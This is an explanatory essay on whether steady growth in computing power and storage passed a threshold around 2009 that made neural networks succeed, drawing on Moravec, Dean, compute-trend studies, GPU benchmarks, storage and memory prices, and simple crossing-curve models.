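# Did growth in computing power and storage cross a threshold that made machine learning work?

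## What does the threshold argument claim?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and the weights together determine the output. A second program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by training the network. It feeds the network examples with known answers, measures how far the outputs are from those answers, and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. The standard way to compute these adjustments is backpropagation, which starts at the last layer and works back to the first, using a formula based on the chain rule from calculus to calculate each layer's corrections from those for the layer after it. Each round changes the network only a little, and training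 can run through thousands or even trillions of examples, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

Most of the methods are old. Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, a one-layer neural network, in the 1950s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in 1986, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence*. Networks in the 1980s were tiny. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield worked with 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, and his computer could not handle 100 units, according to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). Many researchers lost interest in neural networks during the 1990s. From about 2009, neural networks began to overtake other methods, first in speech recognition and soon after in image recognition and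 translation.

The threshold argument is one explanation of the wait of more than twenty years. Training compute and storage became cheaper for decades, and the argument is that they eventually reached the level at which a known method started to work. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a network, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Storage is the capacity to keep data on disk, tape or flash, as distinct from memory, which holds what a processor is working on. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a JASON study for the US Department of Defense, contains the most literal version of the argument. It says that fast graphics processing units (GPUs, chips designed for drawing images) and large labelled data sets "together crossed a qualitative threshold".

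Set out in steps, the argument is as follows.

1. By the late 1980s researchers had, in essentials, the method that later succeeded.
2. On hard practical tasks the method beats its rivals only with a large network and many examples, and therefore only with a great deal of training compute and stored data.
3. Before about 2009 the people who might have tried it at that size could not afford to.
4. The cost of computing and storage fell steadily, and around 2009 the required amount came within their reach.
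5. No other missing ingredient arrived at about the same time.

Conclusion: the surge came when it did because steadily growing resources passed the level that the method needed.

The threshold argument is about timing, so it is narrower than the thesis of Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that methods able to use more computing power are the most effective in the long run. It also implies that the surge would have come more than a decade earlier if the same machines and data had been available in 1995.

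The assumption that nothing else was missing is probably the easiest to attack. University of Waterloo lecture slides attribute to Hinton four reasons why neural networks had disappointed earlier: labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong formula for each unit's response. To the extent that the last two mattered, the method of the 1980s also had to improve.

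### Moravec on the shortage of computing power

Long before the surge, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that artificial intelligence was progressing slowly because its computers were about a million times too weak. He estimated that the human visual system applies a simple filtering operation to the equivalent of 10,000 images of a million pixels each every second. A PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories, would have needed about 160 seconds to filter one such image, making it about 1.6 million times slower. Moravec cut this factor to 100,000 because a program can skip parts of a picture. A second estimate, based on the number of neurons in the nervous system and how fast they switch, gave a factor of about a million.

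He drew an analogy with flight. An aircraft with too little power for its weight is extremely hard to get off the ground, but with enough power "anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. He thought researchers were similarly wasting years searching for efficient shortcuts that might not exist, and that faster machines would let them try impractical schemes and compare them by experiment.

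John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, doubted this. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he called it "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would yield human-level vision even with a billion times the power, though he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. He added that, by Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, a slow demonstration should have been possible.

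This seems right about vision programs in 1976, but it is a weaker argument against methods that must learn from examples, because training repeats the computation for every example. At two days per picture, a single pass through 60,000 pictures would take about three centuries.

Moravec returned to the subject in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he wrote that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). This difference matters for testing the argument. Budgets per machine had fallen as fast as prices. Laboratories had the largest computers available in the 1950s. In the 1970s they used PDP-10s, in the early 1980s many groups bought Vax machines for $100,000, and by the middle of that decade individual researchers had $10,000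 workstations, all of which delivered about 1 MIPS. After 1990 there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the power per program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

He used computer chess as a comparison. Manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving from the 1950s until one beat the world champion in 1997. He also noticed that more power changed which methods people used. In the late 1980s, programs for reading printed text ran on 10-MIPS machines and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once machines passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

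If Moravec was right about the standstill, progress depends on how much computing power one project can afford, and the world's total could grow for decades without much effect on the field. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one that any researcher could use. If it was the typical one, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that concentrating the equipment in 1% of the sites would gain about seven years of hardware progress but leave too few people to do enough trial and error. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but called computer power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time.

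Hanson's other objection seems stronger. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought processing speed limited progress in those fields. Progress there could therefore track hardware without being evidence about fields limited by a lack of encoded knowledge. Moravec replied that human intuition requires both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, conceding at least part of Hanson's point.

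Another problem with Moravec's version is that he changed his threshold. In 1976 he put human equivalence at about a million PDP-10s, or very roughly a million MIPS, and expected that much computing to be available for a million dollars within ten years. In 1998 he put it at 100 million MIPS and expected affordable machines in the 2020s. An estimate that can shift a hundredfold is hard to refute. Both figures were also for human-level machines, so they are of little use in estimating how much computing a good speech recogniser needs.

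### Hwang and Dean, looking back

Hwang (2018) says in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that neural networks needed both computing power and data to reach their current performance. Even if the data had existed earlier, he argues, the lack of computing power would have held them back. He objects to accounts that treat hardware as merely a trigger, because a chip's design matters as well as its speed. GPUs happened to suit neural networks because they carry out many calculations in parallel.

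He also describes cases in which computing power replaces data. AlphaZero, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without records of human games. So the requirement cannot in general be a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed amount of data, because more of one can reduce the need for the other.

In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022), Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, writes that neural networks really needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and that computers reached this threshold from about 2008 thanks to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. When he wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990, on training neural networks in parallel, he was convinced that 64 processors instead of one would let them solve more interesting tasks. The millionfold figure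 is a round one, given in hindsight. Such a rise in 18 years requires a doubling about every eleven months, which is faster than Moore's law is usually taken to run, so specialised chips or larger budgets must have supplied part of it. Dean himself gives much of the credit for the decade after 2011 to new hardware and to free software that made networks easier to build.

None of these three writers says much about storage. CNA, a US research organisation, does mention the falling cost of digital storage together with the growth of available data, alongside faster learning algorithms and GPUs. But cheap disks are at most a precondition, because someone still has to collect and label the photographs stored on them.

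### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who say that computing power crossed a threshold may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

A feasibility threshold is the point at which a known method becomes cheap or fast enough to try at the size it needs. If machine learning crossed such a threshold, the old method should work with little change once it runs at a large enough scale, and teams with unusually powerful hardware should have succeeded early. A failed attempt at full size years earlier would count against the idea, as would a successful version that didn't work without some later invention.

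The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on MNIST, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks used to compare systems) of handwritten digit images. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used plain backpropagation, without the refinements that others thought necessary, and ran it on a graphics card about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Their best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. Training took 114.5 hours. It would have taken about six months on an ordinary 2010 processor, and around ten years on one from the late 1990s, which was at least twenty times slower still.

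This is good evidence for feasibility, but the team also constantly generated slightly distorted training images, and part of that technique dated only from 2003. Storage was not an obstacle, since the 60,000 original images fill less than 50 megabytes. There is also some support from speech recognition, where earlier groups with special-purpose hardware had already made neural networks competitive, as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning for AI*.

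A performance threshold is an amount of compute or data at which measured performance rises abruptly. To find one, researchers would hold the method fixed, increase the resources step by step, and look for a sharp bend that appears in the same place when others repeat the work. A smooth curve would be evidence against a threshold. One common smooth curve is the power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For example, if ten times the compute halves the error rate, an error of 40% falls to 20% after one tenfold increase and to 10% after the next.

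The digit networks showed no visible threshold. As four networks of similar shape grew from 1.3 million weights to 12.1 million, the error fell from 0.49% to 0.46%, 0.41% and 0.35%. That is a narrow range on an easy task, so it is weak evidence against a threshold. Abrupt gains do occur within a single training run. *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (Sejnowski, 2020) describes how the error of 1980s networks barely changed for long periods of training and then dropped sharply. A team that ran out of computer time during one of these plateaus would have had no sign that more training would sharply reduce the error.

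The usefulness threshold is the level of performance at which a steadily improving system becomes worth using for a task. Moravec's 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction on the peaks, and advancing computer performance to a flood that slowly covers one region after another. Price matters as well as skill, and Moravec thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer for work that an ordinary person can do. If the threshold argument is right, scores should improve at much the same rate before and after the surge in products and investment, and different tasks should cross the threshold at different dates. Another explanation would be needed for a break in the trend of the scores, or for a system that had been good and cheap enough for years while nobody used it.

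Speech recognition seems to fit the threshold argument in part. Bengio and colleagues write that the 2009 network that revived interest in the field only slightly beat the best existing system on a standard speech benchmark, and that by 2012 Google had a production version in its voice search on Android phones.

A rapid gain alone is not evidence for any of the three thresholds. One would expect such a gain if a method had just become affordable, if performance began improving faster at a certain scale, or if the systems had just become good enough to attract money and people. One would also expect it from a new idea or a better data set that did not depend on cheaper computing. The neural network that nearly halved the error rate in a 2012 image-recognition contest combined GPUs, more than a million labelled images and some recent changes of method, so the size of its lead doesn't show how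 much each contributed. The absence of a leap doesn't refute the argument either, since the digit experiment is among the best evidence for a feasibility threshold and it beat the previous record by only four digits in 10,000.

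## How fast did computing power and storage grow?

The threshold argument depends on how fast resources grew, and writers often confuse the growth rate of one resource with that of another. Computing power has four common measures: the operations per second that a dollar buys, the operations per second of one chip, the compute used in one training run, and the combined capacity of the world's chips. Their growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a factor of g every year doubles every 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months, so one that grows by a factor of 1.5 a year doubles about every 20 months, and one that grows by a factor of 5 doubles about every 5 months.

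### Four measures of computing power

Chip performance can grow much faster than performance per dollar. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 at about 5.5 times the price in constant dollars, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times more performance. Over those nine years, performance grew roughly 80% a year per chip and 49% a year per dollar. Epoch AI also estimates growth of 49% a year per dollar across all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Within that period, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower.

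Developers also buy more chips. In the leading AI supercomputers, the speed of each chip and the number of chips both grew about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Together, these increased total computing power about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so much of the gain came from larger budgets.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster still, by 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. These rates are roughly consistent, because spending 3.5 times as much, with each dollar buying 1.49 times as much compute, gives about 5.2 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth. These calculations are rough because the periods differ. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's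 Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The world's total is harder to estimate, because chip companies publish few exact sales figures. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI infers the numbers from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023, and that the total stock of capacity tripled in 2025.

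| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49 times | 20 months |
| Operations per chip, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Compute in one training run, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
| World total, capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

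The compute used in a single training run matters most for the threshold argument, because a network benefits only from the operations used to train it. That amount can grow much faster or slower than the price of computing falls. According to Moravec, as prices fell before 1990, researchers bought cheaper machines, and the power available to each program did not grow.

### Training compute since 1952

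*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives a longer record of training runs, covering 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations.

Where a paper did not report its training compute, the researchers estimated it in one of two ways. The first was to multiply the number of operations needed to process one example by the number of examples processed. For the largest of the 2010 digit networks, each of the 12.1 million weights needs roughly two operations to produce an output and four more for the correction, so one pass through 60,000 images takes about 4.4 trillion operations. The second was to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that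 the program achieved. When the researchers compared estimation methods on a few systems, the results agreed to within a factor of about two. The figures cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

Sevilla and colleagues then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against date. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 9 months. They round these doubling times to about 20 and 6 months. At those rates, a thousandfold rise, or about ten doublings, would take about 17 years at the pre-2010 pace and 5 years at the later one.

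The early part of this trend can be reconciled with Moravec's standstill, because longer runs alone could have produced most of the growth up to 1990. The fitted line starts at about 30,000 operations in 1952, which would take a few hundredths of a second on a 1-MIPS machine. By 1990 it reaches roughly 80 billion, which would take about a day on the same machine. Longer runs could not have continued the growth for long after that, since few people can wait a thousand days for a result.

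Dean estimated that neural networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990. The trend line rises only about 2,500-fold between 1990 and 2010, and reaches a millionfold around 2014, several years after neural networks began to beat other methods in speech recognition. So either the first successes needed far less computing power than Dean estimated, or they came from teams that used much more than the trend line shows.

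Sevilla and colleagues found that the growth rate changed around 2010, with "no noticeable discontinuities" in the transition. Their results barely change if the new era starts in 2012 instead. They could have missed a small jump, though, because their data include only 19 systems from the first 58 years, or about one every three years.

The better candidate for a jump came in late 2015, when companies began to train a few systems with far more compute than the rest, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues put the gap at 10- to 100-fold in one place and 100- to 1,000-fold in another. At the earlier rate of growth, an increase of that size would have taken between a year and a half and almost five years. The compute used to train the large systems then doubled every 9.9 months, more slowly than for the others. The reason seems to be cost, which outside estimates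 put at $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017. But Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large systems by eye, chose a statistical cut-off afterwards to match, and say they are not confident in the distinction.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on how one groups the systems. An earlier analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. For nearly the same period, Sevilla and colleagues get 3.7 months when they include all systems and 4.5 months when they leave out the large ones.

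### What changed around 2010

By the late 2000s individual processors had almost stopped getting faster, because higher clock speeds used too much power. Manufacturers instead put several processing cores on a chip. Graphics cards, which already had a mass market because of video games, had hundreds of simple cores.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much a graphics card sped up neural network training. They trained deep belief networks, which learn layer by layer from unlabelled examples, on a desktop machine with a two-core processor, with and without its Nvidia graphics card. Training was 12.9 times faster with the card for their smallest network and 72.6 times faster for the largest, which had 45 million weights. Training the largest on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. A four-layer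 network with about 100 million weights took around a day instead of several weeks. Comparable networks in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

At a doubling every 20 months, these speed-ups are worth about six to ten years of ordinary progress. The compute available for a run therefore jumped for anyone who switched, even though the average across milestone systems only changed slope. People switched at different times, so the new hardware entered the record gradually. Researchers had described using graphics cards for machine learning in 2005 and had trained image networks on them by 2006.

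The highest figure may slightly overstate the graphics card's advantage. Raina and colleagues attribute it to large networks keeping more of the card's cores busy. But in their timings, when the network grew from about 4 million weights to 45 million, the card took 9 times as long and the ordinary processor took 42 times as long. Most of the increase in the speed-up therefore came from the processor slowing down, perhaps because the larger network no longer fitted in the processor's fast on-chip memory.

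The switch to graphics cards cannot explain all the growth in compute after 2010, because it happened only once. Compute that doubles every 5.7 months grows about 40 million times in 12 years. A 70-fold gain from the switch, together with chips that improve by a factor of 1.6 each year, accounts for growth of only about 20,000 times. The remaining factor of roughly 2,000 must have come mainly from spending more to use more chips for longer.

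The bend in the trend may reflect both causes and results of the surge. The graphics cards arrived before the surge and could have helped cause it. Most of the later spending is more plausibly a result, since companies had little reason to pay for huge training runs until smaller ones had worked.

### The size of the networks

Parameter counts, the number of adjustable values in a model (mostly a network's weights), followed a different pattern from training compute. A dataset of 139 systems from 1952 to 2021 shows no break in their growth in 2012, the year of the image-recognition contest that many people treat as the start of the surge. Sevilla and colleagues, summarising that earlier work, report that parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months across all fields between 2000 and 2021. Only language models departed from this trend, between 2016 and 2018, when their doubling time fell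 to 4 to 8 months.

One possible reason is that laboratories moved their largest experiments from images to games and then to language. Game-playing systems use a lot of compute per parameter because they must play millions of games to learn. AlphaZero, for example, had fewer parameters than the winning image network of 2012 but took almost 100,000 times as much compute to train. When laboratories moved their large budgets to language, parameter counts could rise sharply without a matching change in the growth of compute. Parameter counts are therefore a poor substitute for training compute when looking for thresholds.

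### Storage and the supply of data

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated how much information the world's media and devices, from paper and videotape to hard disks, could handle between 1986 and 2007. By 2007 the world could store about 290 billion gigabytes, counted as if everything were optimally compressed. Over the period, capacity grew 23% a year for storage, 28% for two-way telecommunication, and 58% for general-purpose computing. At these rates, storage capacity takes about 33 years to grow a thousandfold, and computing capacity about 15.

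A learning program can use only digital data, and digital storage grew faster than total storage. Digital capacity overtook analog in 2002, according to History of Information's *The Digital Age Begins*, and made up 94% of the total by 2007. If the total kept growing at its average rate, digital storage increased about fivefold in those five years, or 40% a year. That is a rapid shift from analog to digital, but there is no sign of a jump around 2009, although annual averages would hide a short one. The figures measure installed capacity, whether or not anyone used it, as López and Hilbert (2012) explain in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World’s Technological Capacity*.

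Price matters more to a single laboratory. Disk space cost very roughly several thousand dollars a gigabyte in 1990, $10 in 2000 and 10 cents in 2010. A million colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in research at the time, fill about 3 gigabytes without compression. Storing them would have cost perhaps $20,000 in 1990, about $30 in 2000 and 30 cents in 2010. If storage was ever too expensive for a data set of this kind, it had stopped being so about a decade before the surge.

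Pictures were probably scarcer than storage, and the web supplied them. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) used a collection of millions of small colour images that groups at MIT and New York University had gathered online. The images lacked reliable labels, so people had to label a subset by hand before anyone could use it to test object recognition, and cheap disks did not reduce that work.

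For unlabelled data, computing was the tighter limit. Raina and colleagues noted that researchers often trained on a fraction of their examples because using them all would have taken too long. They also pointed to language tasks in which simple methods beat sophisticated ones only because the simple ones could process far more text. So at least some researchers in 2009 already had more stored data than they could process, which fits a feasibility threshold in computing much better than one in storage.

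### Memory as a separate limit

The processor uses the weights at every step of training, so they have to be in memory, where it can reach them quickly. A disk is too slow, however large it is. The graphics card that Raina and colleagues used had 1 gigabyte of memory, enough for at most 250 million weights of four bytes each if it held nothing else.

Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, matters as much as size. The card could read its own memory at about 100 gigabytes a second, while a hard disk of the time could read about a tenth of a gigabyte a second. For the network with 45 million weights, the card took about a third of a second to process a batch of 192 examples and update every weight. Reading the weights once from disk would have taken 1.8 seconds.

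Even moving data between the computer's main memory and the card was slow. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, calculation took only 0.5% of the time and transfers took the rest. By sending the data for 25 such multiplications together, they could raise calculation's share to as much as 25%. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and brought in examples in large blocks. Slow transfers are one reason why a chip's peak speed can overstate the compute a project can use, and why the software needed work before researchers could benefit from the hardware.

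Larger models outgrew any single chip, so engineers had to split the layers among many chips, which made the connections between chips another bottleneck, as Sevilla and colleagues describe. Memory also affects how quickly a trained model runs. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains.

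### Memory and disk prices in 2025 and 2026

In 2009 researchers could use hardware that other people's purchases had made cheap. AI companies are now among the largest buyers, and their demand has pushed prices up. This shows that prices don't always fall, but it doesn't weaken the threshold argument as an account of 2009.

Prices have risen most steeply for DRAM, the main type of working memory. The price of a gigabit rose from 20–30 cents to $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026, or from about $2 to about $15 a gigabyte, according to Counterpoint estimates in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Makers' revenue from DRAM rose 369% in a year, while shipments rose only about 4%. Prices rose partly because manufacturers moved production towards memory for servers and AI chips, leaving less for everything else, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026).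 TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, also became more expensive. The price of a standard 128-gigabit chip rose for 21 months before levelling off at $30.61, TechRadar reported in November. TrendForce nevertheless forecast that flash contract prices would rise 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

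Hard disk prices took longer to rise. The average price rose 46% between September 2025 and January 2026, according to Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices*. By September 2026, disks and flash drives had both doubled in price, as Shanklin (2026) reports in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*. In South Korea, a 16-terabyte disk cost 801,000 won in February 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 시대, HDD도 부족하다... 고용량 제품 가격 급등*. That is about 3.5 US cents a gigabyte, which means the price had fallen by only about two-thirds since 2010, compared with a hundredfold fall in the decade before.

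Demand for storage is growing by around 25% a year, according to a Seagate executive in Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’*. This is close to the 23% annual growth in capacity that Hilbert and López found up to 2007. Seagate had expected demand to grow by less than 20%, so part of the shortage may have arisen because manufacturers planned for slower growth.

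## How can steady growth in resources produce a sudden gain?

Training compute grew faster after about 2010, but the long-run records show no clear jump in either compute or storage. If results improved suddenly, something must have turned a smooth increase in resources into an abrupt increase in performance. This could happen in at least four ways. Training runs could become short enough for people to attempt them. A method that had always performed worse than its rivals could overtake them. A collection of examples could become large enough to contain what a task requires. Or a system could become reliable enough at single steps to complete a long task. Several of these could have happened at once, and they don't all involve the same kind of threshold.

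### Waiting time

The length of a training run depends on the number of operations and the speed of the machine:

training time = operations ÷ speed

In the 2010 experiment on handwritten digits, the graphics card that Cireşan and colleagues used could adjust up to 5 billion weights a second. At that rate, training their best network took about 2 × 10¹⁵ adjustments. A processor from the late 1990s would have made about 6 million a second, so the same run would have taken ten years.

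Starting a ten-year run is usually a mistake, because a machine bought later will overtake it. Five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out the details, half in jest. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine, and a group waits s months before buying a new one, the group finishes after

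s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, waiting to start a job gives an earlier result only if the job would take more than 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26, months on today's computers. For a job that would take ten years, the best plan is to wait about 40 months and then compute for 26, which gives a result in five and a half years.

In practice the limit for a single run is much shorter, since a new method rarely works at the first attempt. If a project needs 30 runs, one after another, and has to finish within 26 months, each run must take less than four weeks. With computing speed doubling every 20 months, it takes about 12 years for a ten-year run to shrink to four weeks. For most of that time nobody has a full-size result, and then within a few years many groups can get one.

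Switching hardware, for example to graphics cards, can cut training time much more abruptly. For the largest network that Raina and colleagues timed, one pass through 50 million examples would take about ten weeks on an ordinary processor and one day on a graphics card.

The number of operations is so large partly because it grows faster than the amount of data. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues point out in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that if the network has to grow in proportion to the data, the number of operations needed for training grows with the square of the number of examples. Because the error generally falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, halving it takes at least 4 times the examples and 16 times the operations. At a doubling every 20 months, a 16-fold increase takes almost seven years.

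The simplest feasibility threshold is based on how long researchers must wait for a network to train. But waiting time alone can't produce a sudden gain in results, because researchers can train smaller networks in the meantime, and scores should rise gradually as the networks grow. The gain looks sudden only if the smaller networks performed too poorly to attract attention. This seems to have happened with the digits, where only the largest of the four networks of similar shape beat the earlier record. The next largest, which trained for 67 hours instead of 114.5, fell just short. With half the computing power, the team probably wouldn't have set a record.

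### Crossing curves

A simple model shows what happens when a method that has a higher error at small scale improves faster than its rival. Let C be the available compute, in arbitrary units. A hand-designed method, in which experts decide what the program should look for, has an error of 0.5 × C^(−0.05). A learned method has an error of 1.0 × C^(−0.12). The numbers are invented, but power laws like these often fit real systems.

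At C = 1, the hand-designed method has half the error of the learned one. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the hand-designed method's error by 11% and the learned method's by 24%. The two errors are equal when C^0.07 = 2, which gives C = 2^(1/0.07), or about 20,000.

| Compute (C) | Error, hand-designed | Error, learned | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
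| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A field that always uses the better method follows the hand-designed curve up to the crossing and the learned curve after it. Its error is about 0.30 just before and just after the crossing, so there is no jump. The trend does steepen, because each tenfold increase in compute now yields about twice as much improvement as before.

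A sudden gain occurs only if researchers neglect the learned method until well after the crossing. If they first try it at C = 1,000,000, the best error drops from 0.25 to 0.19. The hand-designed method would have needed about 240 times as much compute to reach 0.19, which takes 13 years if compute doubles every 20 months. They will have neglected the learned method for a little over nine years, the time compute takes to grow 50-fold from the crossing. With these exponents, the gain, measured in years of earlier progress, is always 1.4 times as long as the neglect (0.07 ÷ 0.05). The size of the gain therefore depends on how long researchers neglected the method, and has little to do with changes in computing in the year they tried it.

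Neglecting the learned method could have been reasonable. At C = 1,000 its error is 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the other method, and most people who ran that comparison would have dropped it. To foresee that it would overtake the other method, they would have had to measure both at several sizes and then assume the slopes would hold over a further 20-fold increase.

Thompson and colleagues ran a simulation that suggests why the slopes might differ. They generated data in which 10 out of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome, then used several statistical models to predict it. An "expert" model used ten factors, nine of them correct. A flexible model started with all 1,000 and used the data to estimate which ones mattered. The expert model did better with few observations, but its error stopped falling because it lacked one of the relevant factors. The flexible model overtook it as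 observations increased.

The flexible model needed 1,500 observations to reach an accuracy that a model given exactly the right ten factors reached with 15. A technique that favours explanations with few factors cut the 1,500 to 175, but reduced the computing needed by much less. The flexible model never overtook the model with the right ten factors, so it can pull ahead only if the experts have missed something. They probably have for photographs and speech, but the simulation used a simple linear formula and can't show by how much the flexible model would then win.

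The best early demonstration with real data comes from work on language. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied the choice between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so nobody had to label examples by hand. They collected a billion words, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and trained several learning programs on larger and larger parts of it. They tested the programs on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and averaged the scores over ten sets of confusable words.

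More text changed which programs did best. A companion paper by Banko and Brill, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, compared five programs. The simplest used only the words on either side of the gap and chose the word that had appeared there most often. It was among the best with a million words of text but the worst with a billion, while the program that was worst with a million improved a great deal. The amount of text also mattered more than the choice of program, since the worst program with about 20 million words beat the best one with a million.

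Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in text, up to a billion words, so the curves had no threshold. But a reader of the published research could easily have seen a jump. Papers at the field's Workshop on Very Large Corpora used training collections of about the same average size in 2000 as in 1995, although the web had by then grown to more than 500 billion words. The collections may have stayed that size partly because a curve drawn only up to a million words seemed to be flattening. Someone who saw only Banko and Brill's results at a million and a billion labelled words would probably have called the difference a breakthrough. In one experiment, the error fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18% to 10% for "among" and "between".

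This is good evidence that rankings at small scale can be misleading. It is weaker evidence about neural networks and computing power, because the resource was text and most of the programs were not neural networks. Computing limits did affect one of the five programs, which could not run on more than 100 million words. Later work has measured similar differences in slope between two neural network designs for text, the LSTM and the Transformer.

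A feasibility threshold is the point where a method becomes feasible "at the size it needs", and that size is set by where the two curves cross. Neither curve has a threshold at which performance jumps, even if the published record does.

### Data coverage

A program that works by finding a close match in a collection may fail almost completely until the collection contains one. *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (Hays and Efros, 2007) describes such a program, which fills the hole left when someone cuts an unwanted object out of a photograph. Earlier programs filled the hole with texture from the rest of the same picture, which fails if the missing part is, for example, the roof of a house. The new program searched other people's photographs for a suitable piece.

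They downloaded about 2.3 million pictures (396 gigabytes), mostly of landscapes and cities, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and did not need to label them. The program reduced each picture to a short numerical summary of the edge directions and colours in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. It compared the damaged picture's summary with all the others and kept the 200 closest scenes. It then slid each scene over the hole to find the best fit with the surrounding 80 pixels, cut along the least visible seam, and blended the edges. The user could choose from the 20 best results.

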